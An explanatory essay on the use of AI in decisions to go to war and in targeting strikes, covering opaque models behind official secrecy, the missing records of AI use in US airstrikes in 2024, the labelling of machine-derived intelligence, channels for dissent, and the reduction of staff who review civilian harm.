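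Renic mainly objects that "success" has no fixed meaning for a model to predict. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. In Libya in 2011, a good model would have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory, but that prediction would not have covered the country's later disintegration. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on body counts and other statistics and underestimated their enemy's will to continue. Renic also worries about action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. A goalkeeper facing a penalty tends to dive even when standing still would be better, and a system that keeps offering options may similarly bias a leader toward acting.

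Leaders without such systems have not shown much sense of tragedy either. Renic concedes that states have long overestimated their chances of victory and have gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. A model that gave a planned invasion a 20 per cent chance of success might restrain a leader whose advisers were afraid to. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in one of the briefs that Erskine collected, suggest that AI could help leaders see that an adversary is acting out of fear. Their example is Able Archer, and such help would have been useful to American analysts in the 1980s.

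The Vietnam War shows that numbers can mislead leaders, but not that machine learning makes leaders less restrained. The British officials and American officers in earlier studies were wary of AI, which counts somewhat against Erskine and Renic. But those studies were brief, and a habit of deferring to software could take years to form. Renic suggests studying this by putting decision-makers in virtual-reality crises, varying the speed, and looking for "suffocation points", where people no longer reason about ethics or feel able to override the system.

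He also recommends "slack", or time kept free for political, legal and moral argument. The prime minister in the invented case had nearly three days of it and used two hours. But slack slows decisions, which can make an attack harder to deter. In another of the briefs, Osonde Osoba describes a hypothetical state whose slow procedures for responsible AI have this effect.

### Secrecy and opaque models

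After the strike, the prime minister in the invented case would probably tell parliament that intelligence had shown an imminent attack. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) explains why legislators would find this claim hard to test. The first black box is official secrecy, and the second, inside it, is a model whose workings people can't readily understand. A legislator with a security clearance could see the secret material and still find only the figure "85 per cent", without an explanation of how the model produced it.

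Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, notes that Congress may not learn whether officials used AI tools to produce a key intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers will also struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially when a private contractor trained it.

Deeks proposes a law to restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security. Agencies would have to report on these uses much as they report on covert action, and to notify Congress of certain decisions. She also suggests a joint committee of Congress on AI and an independent board of experts with access to classified information. Patel supports more reporting but points out that such reporting relies on separate, identifiable actions, whereas a command system may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which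 of the system's outputs matter enough to report. Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to judge what they receive.

Secrecy protected bad advice long before machine learning, as the Iraq estimate shows. The commission that investigated the estimate got past the secrecy only after the war had begun, so accountability came too late to prevent it. Disclosure is possible without such a disaster. Patel cites a law that required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public learned a good deal from the released opinions about how surveillance programmes worked.

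A model may be easier to investigate than a person. Nobody can rerun an analyst's judgement from 2002, but investigators could rerun a model on the same inputs with one report removed and see whether the forecast changed. They could do this without understanding the model's inner workings, but only if the agency had kept the inputs and the exact version of the model.

### Missing records

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student.

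According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a Central Command spokesperson first told reporters that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The same spokesperson later told them that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

Both replies could be true if nobody recorded the use of AI, but then the first is worthless as evidence. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they haven't examined the technology used to choose targets. Investigators who never look for AI will find no indication of it. Records may exist where the spokesperson couldn't search, but that would help al-Rawi's family no more than if there were none. The January 2025 letter of condolence to the family contained nothing about how the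 strike had happened.

Moore also told Bloomberg that every step involving AI "has a human checking in at the end", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. If so, someone could have recorded each check. Besides the image dates, sources and error rates that Congress could require, the record could include the model's version, its output, the reviewer's name and how long the reviewer had the case open. Software could fill in most of this. Even if an officer spent 30 seconds on each record, completing them for all 13,000 targets struck in Iran would have taken about 108 hours in total.

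The *Vincennes* tapes contradicted the crew, which is good evidence that such records help an inquiry. The missing records from 2024 make an inquiry harder. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Records have limits and can be unfair. Erskine and Jenny Davis, a sociologist, point out that organisations can easily document a model's outputs but can't audit particular points in the process that produced them. A log that covers only the final steps would also create a moral crumple zone. In the invented case, it would show that the duty officer confirmed a false alert after four minutes, but not that the integrator chose the display. To avoid this, the log would also have to include decisions about testing, thresholds and displays.

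### Labels and dissent

Marking machine-derived claims is the simplest of these arrangements. Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence. Readers will soon stop noticing a disclosure that appears on nearly everything. It would be more useful to mark individual claims and state whether anyone had checked them against another source.

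Labels can influence readers for better or worse. The West Point cadets, for example, relied on a "well tested" label that contained no information about accuracy. Labels should therefore include information readers can use, such as an error rate under similar conditions.

The Australian-led project behind Erskine's briefs ran from 2022 to 2025 with funding from Australia's Department of Defence, and its researchers discussed their proposals with senior officials. In their 2025 recommendations, the project's researchers say that responsibility for going to war stays with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, whatever the software advises. They also call on governments to document what people and systems are each supposed to do, and to consider an independent regulator to check risk assessments. The proposals are based on research and argument, and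 the briefs describe no trial of them.

Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo recommends that Australia's defence assessment staff include a "challenge function" to question AI-enabled intelligence, with routines that agencies establish before a crisis. This is the closest the project comes to a route for dissent. Raising doubts would be part of someone's job, so an analyst wouldn't need unusual courage to do it.

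Past failures suggest that an objection has to reach someone with the power to delay action, and has to reach them in the objector's own words. The Belgrade officer's doubt never reached a manager who could stop the strike, and the phrase "most agencies believe" made dissent in the Iraq estimate easy to overlook. If an office sends a leader 200 assessments a year, one-paragraph objections to a tenth of them would add 20 paragraphs to the leader's reading. The greater danger is that an unfounded objection could delay the response to a real attack, so urgent cases would need a short deadline for resolving objections.

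These cases show the harm of lacking a good route for dissent, but they aren't evidence that adding one prevents mistakes. A route is also useless if analysts expect to lose their jobs for using it.

### Review after strikes

In her brief for the Australian-led project, Deeks recommends open reviews of AI errors in the field, perhaps modelled on existing reviews of civilian casualties. The idea is sound, but American casualty reviewers would first have to start asking about the technology. Some evidence suggests that reviews change what agencies do. For example, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee adopted a front-page box after the Butler review. It is harder to establish whether the committee's assessments became more accurate as a result.

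The United States has meanwhile been cutting the staff who could do this work. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. Defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

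The centre has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This might help nine people get through more cases, but they would need to check its work, and an assistant that summarises the official file could repeat the error that led to the strike. The centre also scrapped its database of civilian-harm records. Without one, a reviewer can still study a single strike but will find it much harder to discover that the same model or display contributed to ten others.
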